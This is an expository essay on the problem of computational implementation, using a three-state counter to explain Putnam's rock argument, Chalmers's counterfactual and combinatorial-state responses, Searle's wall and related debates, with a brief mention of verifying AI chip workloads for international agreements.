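# Verifying from outside which computation a physical system runs

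## What is being asked: computations, physical systems and kinds of access

Mathematicians define a computation by its states and the rules for moving from one state to the next, without reference to matter. A physicist can describe the voltages in a chip, the chemical concentrations in a brain or the temperature of a rock without mentioning computation. Yet people say that chips run programs, and some say the same of brains. For such a statement to be true, the physical system must stand in some relation to the abstract computation, which philosophers call implementation. One question is what makes it true that a system runs one computation rather than another. Another is what evidence could show an outsider which computation it runs, especially an outsider who can neither give the system inputs nor read its outputs.

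### A counter with three states

Most of the difficulties appear even in a small counter with three states, A, B and C. It reads a string of 0s and 1s, one symbol at a time. A 1 moves it from A to B, from B to C, or from C back to A, and a 0 leaves its state unchanged. A lamp is on in state A and off in B and C.

| State | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | B | on |
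| B | B | C | off |
| C | C | A | off |

An abstract machine of this kind is called an automaton. Rabin and Scott, in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems* (1959), picture one as a black box with a keyboard for typing in symbols and a light that signals yes or no. Their formal definition has four parts: a finite set *S* of states, a table of moves *M* that gives a next state *M*(*s*, σ) for every state *s* and symbol σ, a start state, and a set *F* of states that count as the answer "yes". For the counter, *S* is {A, B, C}, the start state is A and *F* contains only A. The table covers single symbols, and one rule extends it to strings: *M*(*s*, *x*σ) = *M*(*M*(*s*, *x*), σ). The machine reads all of *x* first, then looks up the move for σ from the state it has reached.

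On the input 1101 the counter moves to B, moves to C, holds at C and returns to A. The sequence A, B, C, C, A is its trace on that run. A trace has one more state than the input has symbols, because it includes the start state.

Rabin and Scott describe a machine only by its state just before it reads each symbol. They leave out the many conditions a real machine passes through between symbols, as well as its wires, tubes and relays. This simplification does no harm in mathematics, but it causes considerable trouble for anyone who wants to match an automaton to a physical device, because they must decide which moments and which physical differences count.

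### Function, algorithm and run

"The computation" can mean several things. One is the function, the pairing of inputs with outputs. If someone reads the lamp after the last symbol, the counter computes whether the number of 1s is a multiple of three. Other automata compute the same function, such as one with six states, numbered 0 to 5, that advances on a 1, holds on a 0 and has its lamp on in states 0 and 3. On 1101 its trace is 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, and its lamp goes on, off, off, off, on, as the three-state counter's lamp does. The six-state machine's state also records whether the number of 1s is odd or even, but its lamp doesn't depend on this.

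It can also mean the algorithm, the step-by-step method that gets from input to output. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, give the example of sorting a list, which a computer can do by bubble sort or merge sort with the same result. They point out the same distinction in the foundations of computing, where Alan Turing proved that his machines and Alonzo Church's lambda calculus compute the same functions, which does not make them the same method. In cognitive science the distinction goes back to David Marr, who separated what a system computes and why, the algorithm and representations it uses, and the hardware that carries the algorithm out. Several algorithms can compute the same function, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, and one algorithm can run on several kinds of hardware, such as neurons or silicon. Campero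 and colleagues acknowledge that what makes two physical processes instances of the same algorithm is still in dispute. It is not obvious whether the six-state counter follows a different algorithm from the three-state one or the same algorithm with useless memory attached.

Finally, a single run may not reveal the machine's whole table. The run on 1101 uses four of the six entries in the counter's table, leaving out those for a 0 in state A and a 0 in state B. Each of those two entries could hold any of three states, so nine different tables produce the trace A, B, C, C, A on this input, and only one of them is the counter's. The tables differ in their counterfactuals, that is, in what the machine would have done had its state or input been different. For example, had the first symbol been 0, the counter would have stayed in A. Much of the philosophical argument is over whether facts about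 what would have happened can help to settle what a machine is computing now.

### The problem of implementation

The counter can be built from a brass wheel with three notches. A pawl pushes the wheel a third of a turn whenever someone presses a key marked 1, and a key marked 0 does nothing. At one of the three positions, a contact closes and the lamp comes on. An engineer could instead use two memory cells on a chip, with the voltage pairs low-low, low-high and high-low standing for A, B and C.

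In both cases someone has supplied a mapping, a rule that assigns computational states to physical states. (It is also called a decoding when an observer uses it to read a system.) The mapping has to discard much of the physical detail. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* points out, physical descriptions generally ascribe uncountably many states to a system, whereas a machine table has at most countably many. The usual remedy is to group physical states into classes or to use only some of them. For example, wheel positions of 119 and 120 degrees both count as B, and the voltage pair high-high gets no letter.

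The problem of implementation is to say what must be true of a physical system for it to implement a given computation. Wiggershaus, in *Implementation-as*, divides the problem into two parts. COMP covers the conditions under which a system computes at all, and IDENT covers the conditions under which it implements one computation rather than another. *Implementation as Resemblance* (2020) illustrates the first part with laptops and calculators, which compute, and rocks and tables, which apparently do not. It illustrates the second with two laptops, one computing dot products and the other Fourier transforms.

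The brass wheel shows why the parts need separate treatment. Hardly anyone would deny that it computes something, but which automaton it implements is less clear once the maker cuts six notches instead of three and puts lamp contacts at two opposite positions. The wheel is the six-state counter if each notch is mapped to its own state, and the three-state counter if opposite notches are mapped to the same state. *Implementation, individuation, and triviality in computational theories* complains that writers often treat the two parts as one, and partly blames triviality arguments, which are arguments that, under some definition of implementation, nearly every physical system runs nearly every computation.

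On the COMP side, simulating a system can also be confused with showing that the system computes. A programmer can simulate a river or a planetary system, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that it does not follow that the river computes anything. A description can closely fit the behaviour of a system that does no computing, and an account of implementation should either respect that difference or explain why it is an illusion.

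Accounts of implementation mostly start from a mapping and then disagree about what else to require. Kersten (2026), in *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, a review of a recent book on the problem, mentions appeals to causal structure, meaning and mechanism. The choice affects what counts as a malfunction. Suppose the pawl wears down and the wheel sometimes fails to advance on a 1. A purely causal account treats the worn wheel as correctly implementing a different automaton, while a mechanistic account, which appeals to what the parts are for, treats it as a faulty counter.

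### What makes it so, and how anyone could know

If the brass wheel is locked in a box and the lamp is removed, the wheel still turns or holds as before, even though nobody outside can tell which. Their ignorance doesn't show that there is no fact about what the wheel is doing. Finding a decoding that turns the box's vibrations into A, B, C, C, A is also not enough to show that the counter is inside, because an observer with enough freedom in choosing the decoding can turn almost anything into that sequence.

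In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) distinguish interpretation, which is an observer's labelling, from implementation, which they take to be a fact about the system's own organisation. In their example of a transistor, calling a certain voltage "1" is a convention, and so is the threshold between high and low. Once engineers have fixed the threshold, the device determines whether the voltage opens the gate and changes what the circuit does next. They concede that a single trajectory, taken alone, fits many descriptions, but argue that real mechanisms are organised spaces of possible trajectories. For the counter, this means the whole table, including the two entries that the run on 1101 left out.

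Wiggershaus argues that physical computation occurs when agents use material systems as tools to compute a function. On this view, whether a system implements a computation depends on its users and their agreed interpretation as well as on the system itself.

The question about facts and the question about evidence are distinct, but the answer to the first determines what evidence is relevant to the second. If implementing a computation depends partly on what the system would have done in other circumstances, a perfect record of one run does not settle which computation it ran. If Wiggershaus is right, no measurement of the wheel, however precise, could be enough, and an investigator would also have to learn something about the people who press the keys.

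### Four kinds of access

The weakest kind of access is passive measurement from outside, where the observer has only what leaks out of the box. The pawl clicks when the wheel moves, so on the input 1101 a listener hears two clicks, a gap and another click. The gap may mean a 0 or that nobody pressed a key. A wheel with six or seven notches would have clicked in the same way. With chips, the leaks include heat and power draw. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes infrared imaging that can pick out undeclared data centres by their heat, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the current flowing into an AI chip.

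Rabin and Scott imagined an observer who can choose inputs and read outputs. If the observer types 11 and sees that the lamp is off, this rules out a machine that turns its lamp on after every even number of 1s. Such an observer can learn much more than one who listens to clicks. But no input string, however long, can distinguish the three-state counter from the six-state one, because their lamps are either both on or both off after every input.

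Recording the inside would distinguish them immediately. A camera on the wheel, together with a decoding from angles to states, gives the trace. The camera cannot record a run that never took place, so after the input 1101 all nine tables remain possible. The film also cannot show whether the wheel holds the count or is a dial that follows a count held elsewhere in the box.

Someone who can intervene inside the system can set a part to a chosen value and watch what follows. For example, they can turn the wheel to B by hand, press 0, and see whether the wheel stays at B, which fills in one of the missing entries. If the wheel is only a dial, turning it will make no difference to when the lamp next comes on.

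Having one of these kinds of access does not imply having another. A neuroscientist may be able to stimulate cells in a brain but have little control over what the brain takes in, and an engineer may record every signal on a circuit board without permission to touch it.

People who investigate AI systems use their own terms for access, which only partly match the ones used here. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a white-box investigator has the model's internals and the records of how its makers produced it, a grey-box investigator has logs and prompts but not the model, and a black-box investigator has only inputs, outputs and externally observable behaviour. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses a similar scale, on which black-box access is the ability to query a system, and adds "outside-the-box" access to such things as source code and training data. Even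 the weakest access on either scale includes inputs and outputs, which a person with only a current probe lacks. An investigator with the strongest access can use a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to work out what a chip would do if it ran the model, but this doesn't establish whether a particular chip ran it at a particular time.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* deals more closely with the outsider's position. It sorts ten methods by what the inspected country must allow. Some need little or no access, some need the country's approval, and others depend on rules about the hardware itself.

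### Why people ask

Governments may one day want to limit what others do with AI. Such rules could require verification, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) defines as checking that all parties follow them. The proposal in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) includes checks that chips do only permitted work, such as inference on existing models, and no large-scale training. Training adjusts a model's parameters on data, and inference uses the finished model to produce outputs. The same chips can do both, so an inspector can't tell which is happening by counting them. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), the operator, who controls the machines, has to show the verifier, an outside party, that the chips ran no undeclared workloads, or kinds of work.

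All of this is IDENT applied to real machines. Nobody doubts that the chips compute, and the verifier only needs to identify the class of program they run, not the exact program. Such verification is still hypothetical. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, but the arrangement has no verification mechanism, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

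Philosophers had a reason to ask which computation a physical system runs long before anyone proposed such agreements. Computational functionalism is the view that running the right computation is enough for having a mind or being conscious. Chalmers (2012) defends a claim of this kind, the thesis of computational sufficiency, in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) calls computational functionalism probably the dominant view among computer scientists, and treats it as one form of a broader functionalism in which the causal roles that matter need not be computational. Part of the appeal of computational functionalism, and part of what its critics dislike, is that on this view it does not matter what the system is made of. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) describes the position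 as holding that the organisation that matters for consciousness could in principle exist in different physical substrates.

For a computational functionalist, whether a machine has a mind depends on what it implements, so a vague definition of implementation leaves it unclear which machines have minds. Campero and colleagues distinguish two versions of the view. In the first, which they associate with Turing, computing the right functions is enough, so two machines that always give the same answers cannot differ in whether they have a mind. In the second, which they associate with Chalmers among others, the algorithm also matters, so the two machines might differ. Both versions need a definition of implementation that some physical systems fail to meet. If the definition is so loose that a rock runs every automaton, as Hilary Putnam argued, a functionalist who accepts it must also accept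 that the rock has every mind an automaton could have.

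## Putnam's argument that a rock runs every automaton

Putnam's argument relies on a definition of implementation that is very easy to satisfy. Philosophers call it the simple mapping account. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which traces it to Putnam's own papers of the 1960s, a physical system S implements a computation C just in case two conditions hold:

1. There is a mapping *f* from the physical states of S, or from groups of them, to the states of C.
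2. For every transition in C from a state X to a state Y, if S is in a physical state that *f* maps to X, it then goes into one that *f* maps to Y.

The "if" in the second condition is a material conditional, which is false only when S actually is in an X-state and does not go on to a Y-state. The condition therefore holds automatically if S is never in an X-state, and it implies nothing about what S would have done in other surroundings. The conditions also do not limit which physical states *f* may group together.

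Some philosophers like the account because it is this permissive. Schweizer (2019), in *Computation in Physical Systems: a Normative Mapping Account*, points out that people model ticket machines and traffic-light controllers as finite automata whenever it is useful, without examining their causal structure. Putnam used the account to attack computational functionalism.

### The theorem

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton. A rock is an open system because outside influences such as light and gravity can reach it. The automata in the proof have no inputs or outputs, and each state has exactly one successor. The three-state counter does take inputs, but if someone types only 1s, it behaves like an automaton without them. Over seven intervals it passes through A, B, C, A, B, C, A.

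Putnam's main premise, which he calls the Principle of Noncyclical Behavior, is that an open system is never in the same maximal state at two different times. A maximal state is the system's complete physical condition. His reason is that signals from natural clocks, such as the solar system or decaying radioactive atoms, constantly reach every open system. For example, nothing can shield a rock from gravity, so its maximal state always reflects the time in some way.

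Putnam next divides a period, say 12:00 to 12:07, into seven one-minute intervals. Let s1 be the set of maximal states the rock passes through from 12:00 up to, but not including, 12:01. Let s2 be the set for the next minute, and so on up to s7. Since no maximal state recurs, no state belongs to two of these sets.

The sets can then be grouped to match the counter:

- A is s1 or s4 or s7.
- B is s2 or s5.
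- C is s3 or s6.

At 12:00 the rock is in s1 and therefore in A. At 12:01 it enters s2, which is B, and at 12:02 it enters s3, which is C. At 12:03 it is in A again, although its physical state is new. Within the seven minutes, B always follows A, C always follows B and A always follows C, so by the simple mapping account the rock has run the counter. The argument needs the premise about maximal states because, as Chrisley explains in *Why Everything Doesn't Realize Every Computation* (1995), a physical state that occurred in both s2 and s3 would count as two computational states at once, making the mapping ambiguous.

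The grouping is easier to understand with a single quantity, such as temperature, in place of maximal states. Suppose the rock starts at 20 degrees and warms by a tenth of a degree a minute. Then A is the condition of being between 20.0 and 20.1 degrees, or between 20.3 and 20.4, or between 20.6 and 20.7. Putnam uses the clock times only to pick out the states, so a rock at 20.35 degrees is in A at any hour. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, says that some critics misread Putnam when they complain that his states vary with time.

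Others find such groupings unnatural. Chalmers doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would rule them out, and the line would have to be objective if having a mind is an objective matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Godfrey-Smith has since proposed such a line, requiring the physical states that map to one computational state to be physically similar. The warming rock would presumably fail this test, since 20.15 degrees counts as B but lies between two temperatures that count as A.

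The same proof works for automata other than the counter, with a different grouping, and for longer runs, with more intervals. The theorem also covers brains. Shagrir argues in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that his own brain would therefore implement every automaton, so if implementing the right automaton is enough for a mind, his brain should have every possible mind at once.

### What the theorem would cost

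If Putnam is right, people can't explain or predict a system's behavior by identifying the program it runs. *Computation in Context* (Curtis-Trudel, 2024) gives the example of a laptop whose sorting time grows with the square of the list's length. The natural explanation is that the laptop runs selection sort and would have been faster with mergesort. But if it runs every program, it also runs mergesort, so the explanation fails. Similarly, knowing which pathfinding program a robot runs should let people predict its path. If the robot runs all of them, it could take any path, and people can only pick out a matching program afterwards.

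Chrisley traces the failure of prediction to the way Putnam builds his mapping. The mapping groups only the states the rock passed through between 12:00 and 12:07. It doesn't show which physical state the rock will be in at 12:08, so no one can tell in advance what will count as the next B. Someone who wants the rock to keep "counting" must wait to see which state it enters and then add that state to the mapping. An outside observer therefore can't treat a decoding made after the event as evidence, however well it fits.

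### Whether one state causes the next

Putnam tried to prove that the rock's being in A causes it to go into B, because he did not think a matching sequence of states was enough. He used a second premise, that electromagnetic and gravitational fields are continuous except at isolated points. The signals from a clock form a kind of image on the rock's surface and another just inside it. If the inside of the rock at 11 o'clock were combined with its surface at 12, an image of a hand at 11 would lie against an image of a hand at 12, and the fields would jump across the whole surface, which the premise rules out. So only one interior fits the surface at any given time. A being with unlimited mathematical ability who knew that the rock was in A and knew the conditions on its surface could therefore work out the rock's exact maximal state. If the being also knew the surface conditions at later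 times, it could calculate everything that followed, including the move into B.

Chrisley doubts the part about clocks, because a maximal state could recur in at least two cases. A device might receive identical ticks and merely flip between two states, or the signals might cancel out in a system midway between two clocks. Chalmers is willing to grant the principle, because a proof that every system that never repeats itself runs every automaton would be troubling enough. He objects that the calculation uses the surface conditions during the later interval, including any sunshine or knocks the rock receives then. If A is to cause B, the state in the first interval must determine by itself what comes next.

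The two sides also disagree about causation. Putnam takes his notion of it from mathematical physics and admits that this notion is in some ways less reasonable than the common-sense one. In his example, Smith drops a stone on a glass and his face twitches at the same moment. If the only alternative course of events has neither the drop nor the twitch, the twitch predicts the breaking glass as well as the drop does, and the formalism does not distinguish the two. Chrisley replies that a notion that can't separate a cause from a coincidence isn't a notion of causation. He argues that Putnam has shown at most that people who see causation everywhere will also see computation everywhere.

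### Unreliable transitions and missing states

The more influential criticism concerns what the rock would have done in other circumstances. Chalmers argues that the "if" in a definition of implementation must be stronger than a material conditional. It must mean that if the system were in the first state, however it got there, it would go into the next. He calls this a strong conditional, and Putnam's rock fails to satisfy it in two ways.

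The transitions that did occur were not reliable. If a cloud had covered the sun halfway through the third minute, when the rock was in C, the rock might have cooled below 20.2 degrees and gone back into B. But a counter fed 1s always goes from C to A. Putnam's construction guarantees a match only for the weather that day.

The rock also has nothing corresponding to states that the run never visits. Suppose the automaton has another state, D, which leads to A. A machine that starts in A loops forever without reaching D, so no physical state of the rock is assigned to D. The simple mapping account allows this, because a conditional about D is automatically true of a system that is never in D. Someone could assign an unused physical state to D, say a temperature of 35 degrees, but there is no reason to expect a rock at 35 degrees to go next into one of the conditions grouped as A.

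Chalmers therefore tightens the definition by requiring the mapping to cover every state of the automaton. For every transition in the automaton's table, a physical state that maps to the first formal state must also cause one that maps to the second. He concludes that Putnam's rock reproduces only a trace of the automaton, an observation he credits to Joseph O'Rourke. Machines with different tables can share a trace, as the counter's run on 1101 showed.

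On some theories, A causes B only if B would not have happened without A, which depends on what happens in the possible worlds most similar to the actual one. Putnam objected that similarity between possible worlds is even vaguer than computation. Chalmers does not need to measure similarity, since he requires only that A lead to B in all, or perhaps most, of the situations in which the system is in A. He compares this requirement to a law of nature. An attraction that held only between 12:00 and 12:07 today, because of unusual conditions, would not be a law of gravity.

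### A clock and a dial

Chalmers then shows that a small change to the rock meets both objections. The rock needs a clock and a dial. A clock is any part that reliably goes through a sequence of distinct states whatever happens around it, and a dial is a part with as many positions as needed that stays wherever someone sets it. Radioactive decay might provide the clock, and marks on the rock's surface could serve as the dial. Chalmers proves that every system with both parts implements every automaton without inputs, even under the tightened definition.

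In the state [*i*, *j*], the clock is at tick *i* and the dial is at position *j*. The clock advances by itself and the dial stays put, so [1, 1] leads to [2, 1], then to [3, 1], and so on. In the actual run the dial is at 1, and these states get the letters A, B, C, A, B, C, A as before. D does not appear in this run, so [1, 2] gets D, and the states after it get the letters that follow D in the automaton.

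| Dial | Tick 1 | Tick 2 | Tick 3 | Tick 4 | Tick 5 | Tick 6 | Tick 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | A | B | C | A |
| 2 | D | A | B | C | A | B | C |

The system is now in A when it is in any of [1, 1], [4, 1], [7, 1], [2, 2] or [5, 2]. Except at the last tick, each of these leads reliably to a state labelled B. The counterfactual that was missing is now true as well, since if the dial had stood at 2 at the start, the system would have been in D and, one tick later, in A. An automaton with more unvisited states may need more dial positions, but the procedure is the same.

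The last column causes a minor difficulty because the table does not show what follows [7, 1]. Chalmers removes this difficulty by letting the clock run through an infinite sequence of states and mapping all of them, which he thinks is not especially unrealistic for continuous systems.

Requiring reliable transitions and a full set of states therefore does not rule out rocks. The same clock and dial would work for any other automaton without inputs, with only the letters in the table changed. Chalmers attributes this to the simple structure of such automata. Without inputs, each state has only one successor, so the machine consists of one or more lines of states that end in loops. In this example, D leads directly into the loop A, B, C. A clock has enough structure to match that, so Chalmers argues that automata without inputs are the wrong tool for describing a mind.

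### Adding inputs and outputs

The original counter has two keys for input and a lamp for output, and a rock has neither. Putnam accepts that people can't map inputs and outputs as freely as internal states, so he claims only that any system with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton with those inputs and outputs. In his example, an object receives the string 111111 at 12:00 and prints 11 at 12:07. The object's internal states during those seven minutes can be grouped to match those of any machine that would do the same.

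When the brass wheel with three notches receives the input 1101, it ends at the notch where it began, but its total state is new, if only because the metal is slightly more worn. We can therefore label its five successive total states 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, which is the trace of the six-state counter. The lamp also goes on and off at the right moments. By Putnam's reasoning, the wheel runs the six-state machine as well as the three-state one, although it has nothing that keeps track of odd and even.

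Putnam also objected that "'functionalism', if it were correct, would imply behaviorism!" Behaviourism holds that to have a mind is to be disposed to behave in certain ways. Functionalists thought they had improved on it by taking account of what happens between input and output. But if every system with the right behaviour has every internal organisation that could produce it, then requiring a particular organisation excludes none of those systems.

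The objection about counterfactuals applies more strongly here. The labels on the wheel's total states fit the run on 1101, but they don't settle what would have happened on another string. A clock no longer helps, because it moves to the same second tick whether the first key pressed is 0 or 1. The counter should be in A in one case and in B in the other, and a single physical state can't represent both.

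Chalmers again finds a way to rescue the argument. He replaces the clock with an input memory, a part that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. A paper tape that records each key press would do. For the wheel with such a tape, the mapping to the six-state counter is simple: count the 1s on the tape, divide by six and take the remainder. Pressing 1 always moves the system from a tape labelled 4 to one labelled 5, and pressing 0 always leaves the label as it was. The lamp comes from the wheel and is correct for every string. All the strong conditionals hold, so the three-notch wheel with a tape implements the six-state counter. (A dial is needed only for automata with states that no input reaches.)

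In Chalmers's own example, one machine outputs zero whatever its input, and another does a long calculation to determine whether its input is prime, then outputs zero either way. If the first machine has a tape and a dial, it implements the second. Chalmers calls this result counterintuitive but sees no way to avoid it for automata whose states have no internal parts. He considers requiring that the tape be causally relevant to what the machine does, but doubts that this would work, because the second machine's long calculation doesn't affect its output either. He prefers to use the combinatorial-state automaton, whose separate components must match separate parts of the physical system.

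Putnam also argues independently that functionalism leads to behaviourism. Any two finite automata whose outputs depend on their inputs in the same way implement a common simpler automaton. For example, the six-state and three-state counters both implement the three-state counter. If their extra structure makes no difference to the mind, two systems that behave alike must have the same mind. To avoid this conclusion, a functionalist has to say either that the extra structure can matter or that minds don't depend on automata of this simple kind.

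Restricting the mapping by inputs and outputs excludes the rock and every machine that computes the wrong function, but it does not distinguish between two methods of computing the same function. Even these exclusions depend on deciding beforehand what counts as an input or an output. Chrisley notes that inputs and outputs would cause Putnam no further trouble if he could label the conditions on a system's surface after the event, as he labels its internal states. If an output has to be a character on a video display, Chrisley's office wall is excluded, because changes in the wall do not affect the display. Shagrir thinks this should give functionalists little comfort. They wanted the difference between a person and a rock to lie in the complexity of their organisation, but if Putnam is right, it lies only in the kinds of input and output each can handle.

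### The pail and the wall

Two shorter arguments usually appear beside Putnam's. The older one, named after Ian Hinckfuss, dates from the 1970s, and William Lycan first discussed it in print in 1981. A pail of water contains an enormous number of microscopic processes. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lycan asks whether all this activity might by chance realise a human program for a short time. Putnam needs only a long enough list of different total states, which he groups to obtain the match, whereas Hinckfuss appeals to the many parts of the water and their interactions, which might briefly fall into the right pattern by luck. A stricter definition of implementation makes that coincidence far less likely, but not impossible.

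The other argument comes from Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his presidential address to the American Philosophical Association. He said that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word-processing program, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same form as the program. He added that a big enough wall would be running any program, including any that the brain runs. Searle gave no proof. Schweizer credits Jack Copeland with supplying one in 1996, although Copeland rejected the simple mapping account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Copeland considers the mappings illegitimate because someone constructs them after the computation is already given, and that person has to do what the computational description was supposed to do.

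Searle thought that a tighter definition of computation, with requirements such as causal relations between program states, would probably avoid the conclusion that everything runs every program. He thought it would leave a deeper problem, which is that nothing is a 0 or a 1 except to someone who treats it as one. Chalmers replies that whether Searle's wall runs WordStar is an objective question, and that the answer is almost certainly no, because the wall's molecules would not have gone through the program's other transitions if the wall had been in a different state.

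## Causal structure as the test of implementation

Several definitions of implementation keep the simple mapping account's mapping from physical states to computational states but replace its material conditional with a stronger link between successive physical states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares these definitions using the example of a rock in the early morning sun.

### A warming rock read as 0101

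In a small-scale version of Putnam's construction, the rock warms from a temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. The automaton it supposedly implements has two states, 0 and 1, and switches at every step. An engineer could build one by wiring the output of a NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, back to its input. If T and T+2 count as 0, and T+1 and T+3 count as 1, the rock passes through 0, 1, 0, 1, so on the simple mapping account it implements the gate.

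A counterfactual account requires the transitions to hold in other circumstances too. The rock fails this test because a rock at T may cool in the evening instead of warming. A causal account, such as Chrisley's or Chalmers's, requires each physical state to cause the next. The rock fails this test too, because the sun, rather than the rock's being at T, brings it to T+1. A dispositional account, which Colin Klein defended in 2008, requires the system to have a disposition to make each transition, as salt has a disposition to dissolve in water. A rock has no disposition to grow warmer whenever it is at T.

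The three accounts can disagree about other systems. Suppose the brass counter turns a dial on the front of its box. Whenever the dial shows B and someone presses 1, it moves to C, and it would have done so on other days and after other inputs. On a loose counterfactual account, the dial might therefore count as a counter, but on a causal account it does not, because its being at B plays no part in moving it to C. An object can also have a disposition when the matching counterfactual is false because something would interfere. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, although it would not break if dropped. Klein relies on dispositions to answer Tim Maudlin's argument about the unused parts of machines.

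The rock fails to implement the two-state automaton partly because of the weather. On a steady hotplate in an insulated room, the rock and the plate together form a clock in Chalmers's sense while the rock keeps warming. This clock implements the automaton even without a dial, because the run visits both states. So a stronger conditional alone is not enough here either.

### States with separate parts

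Chalmers's remedy is to replace the automaton with a combinatorial-state automaton (CSA), whose state is a list of components, [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ], each with a finite number of possible values. A separate rule for each component gives its next value as a function of the whole current list and any inputs.

A two-bit counter is about the smallest useful example. It has two components, x and y, each of which can be 0 or 1. At every step, y becomes not-y, and x becomes x XOR y, which is 1 when exactly one of x and y is 1.

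| x | y | Next x | Next y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The machine counts from zero to three in binary, going from 00 to 01, 10, 11 and back to 00. To implement it, a physical system needs one part for x, another for y, and a mapping from the conditions of each part to 0 and 1. Each row of the table then becomes a strong conditional: if the two parts are in conditions that map to the current values, this reliably causes them to enter conditions that map to the next values. Two memory cells on a chip would implement the machine if they were wired so that the y cell controls whether the x cell flips.

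Chalmers requires each component to have its own physical region. Without this requirement, a brass wheel with four notches that advances one notch at every step would implement the two-bit counter. Someone could say that y is 1 at notches 2 and 4, and that x is 1 at notches 3 and 4. These values follow the table, but the wheel has no separate parts that hold x and y. Chalmers shows that, without the requirement, any system that implemented a plain automaton with four unstructured states would also implement the counter, so dividing the state into components would add nothing.

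With two memory cells, someone can flip y and leave x alone. If the cells hold 00 and nobody touches them, x is still 0 after the next step, but if someone first flips y to 1, x becomes 1. The x cell therefore has to respond to the y cell, an interaction between parts that the single wheel lacks.

The table has four rows because two components with two values each have 2² combinations. In general, *n* components with *k* values each have *k*ⁿ combinations, and each combination needs its own conditional. Ten bits need 1,024 conditionals, and twenty bits need more than a million. In the paper he wrote in 1993, Chalmers uses this growth to estimate how often a complex CSA would be implemented by chance. With 1,000 components of 10 values each, there are at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰ conditionals, and each specifies one of at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible next states. The chance that an arbitrary set of physical states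 satisfies them all is less than one in (10¹⁰⁰⁰)^(10¹⁰⁰⁰). For the two-bit counter, the same calculation gives a chance of one in 4⁴, or one in 256.

This estimate assumes that every next state is equally likely and that the mapping is fixed in advance. But someone looking for an implementation can choose the mapping after examining the system. For the two-bit counter, choosing which part is x and which condition counts as 1 only improves the odds from 1 in 256 to 1 in 64. A wall offers vastly more ways to divide it into regions and group the conditions of each region. The estimate is therefore good evidence that complex CSAs do not occur by luck under a given mapping, but much weaker evidence that nobody could contrive a mapping that works.

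### False implementations made on purpose

In "Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?" (1996), Chalmers tries to contrive a trivial implementation of a combinatorial-state automaton (CSA) with three components. He looks for a version of the input memory, the tape that allowed a three-notch wheel to implement a six-state counter.

Chalmers first gives each part a record of past inputs. This fails because the other two parts don't affect a part's next record, whereas the CSA will almost certainly require them to affect its next value. So he makes every part copy the records of all three parts at every step. Each new record then shows which combination of records preceded it, and he can assign it whatever value the CSA requires. All the conditionals now hold, but the records triple in length at every step. After 100 steps they are 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, times as long. A CSA complex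 enough to describe a brain would have many more than three components, and he calculates that its false implementation would outgrow the universe within a fraction of a second of the brain's life.

He concludes that probably no physically possible system could pass this way. He would still like to exclude the physically impossible systems that could, since they seem to lack the right causal structure. He suggests requiring one uniform mechanism behind each formal transition, or requiring the parts to be causally relevant to what the system does, but admits it is not obvious how to spell out either idea.

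In another respect the definition may be too strict. A computer with virtual memory can store a variable's value wherever there is free space and use a pointer to find it. No fixed region holds that variable, so the computer does not satisfy the definition for a program it plainly runs. One solution Chalmers considers is that the computer implements a more complex CSA, which includes the pointers, and that a purely mathematical relation connects this CSA to the simpler one.

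### Machines without inputs or outputs

Putnam's argument worked best against automata without inputs, so these are a hard test for CSAs. Chalmers has reason to want CSAs to pass it, because a person who is blind, deaf and paralysed may still have a mind. He answers first that such a person does have inputs, at the optic nerve or the visual cortex, which happen not to receive any signals. He also answers that a CSA can have a complex structure without inputs. Even without them, if one neuron in the person's brain were in a different state, other neurons would behave differently.

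Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, argues that finite CSAs without inputs still have trivial implementations, very similar to those that CSAs were supposed to avoid. The two-bit counter is a CSA of this kind, and a pair of clocks is close to a trivial implementation of it. Suppose two clocks, each with four positions, sit in separate boxes and someone starts them together. Labelling the left clock's positions 0, 0, 1, 1 gives x, and labelling the right clock's positions 0, 1, 0, 1 gives y. The pair then cycles through 00, 01, 10, 11. Each bit has its own region, every transition is reliable and every row of the table occurs, although nothing passes between the boxes.

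The clocks depart from the table only when they are out of step. Suppose both are at their first position, so that the state is 00, and someone moves the right clock on by one. The state is now 01, and x should go to 1, but the left clock moves to its second position, where x is still 0. Chalmers can exclude the clocks by requiring that the parts vary independently and that the table hold for every combination of their conditions. However, his definition for automata without components allows a mapping to leave out physical states that the system cannot reach from certain starting states. If the same allowance applies to CSAs and the clocks always start in step, they count as an implementation. An account that relies on independent parts therefore needs to specify which starting states it covers.

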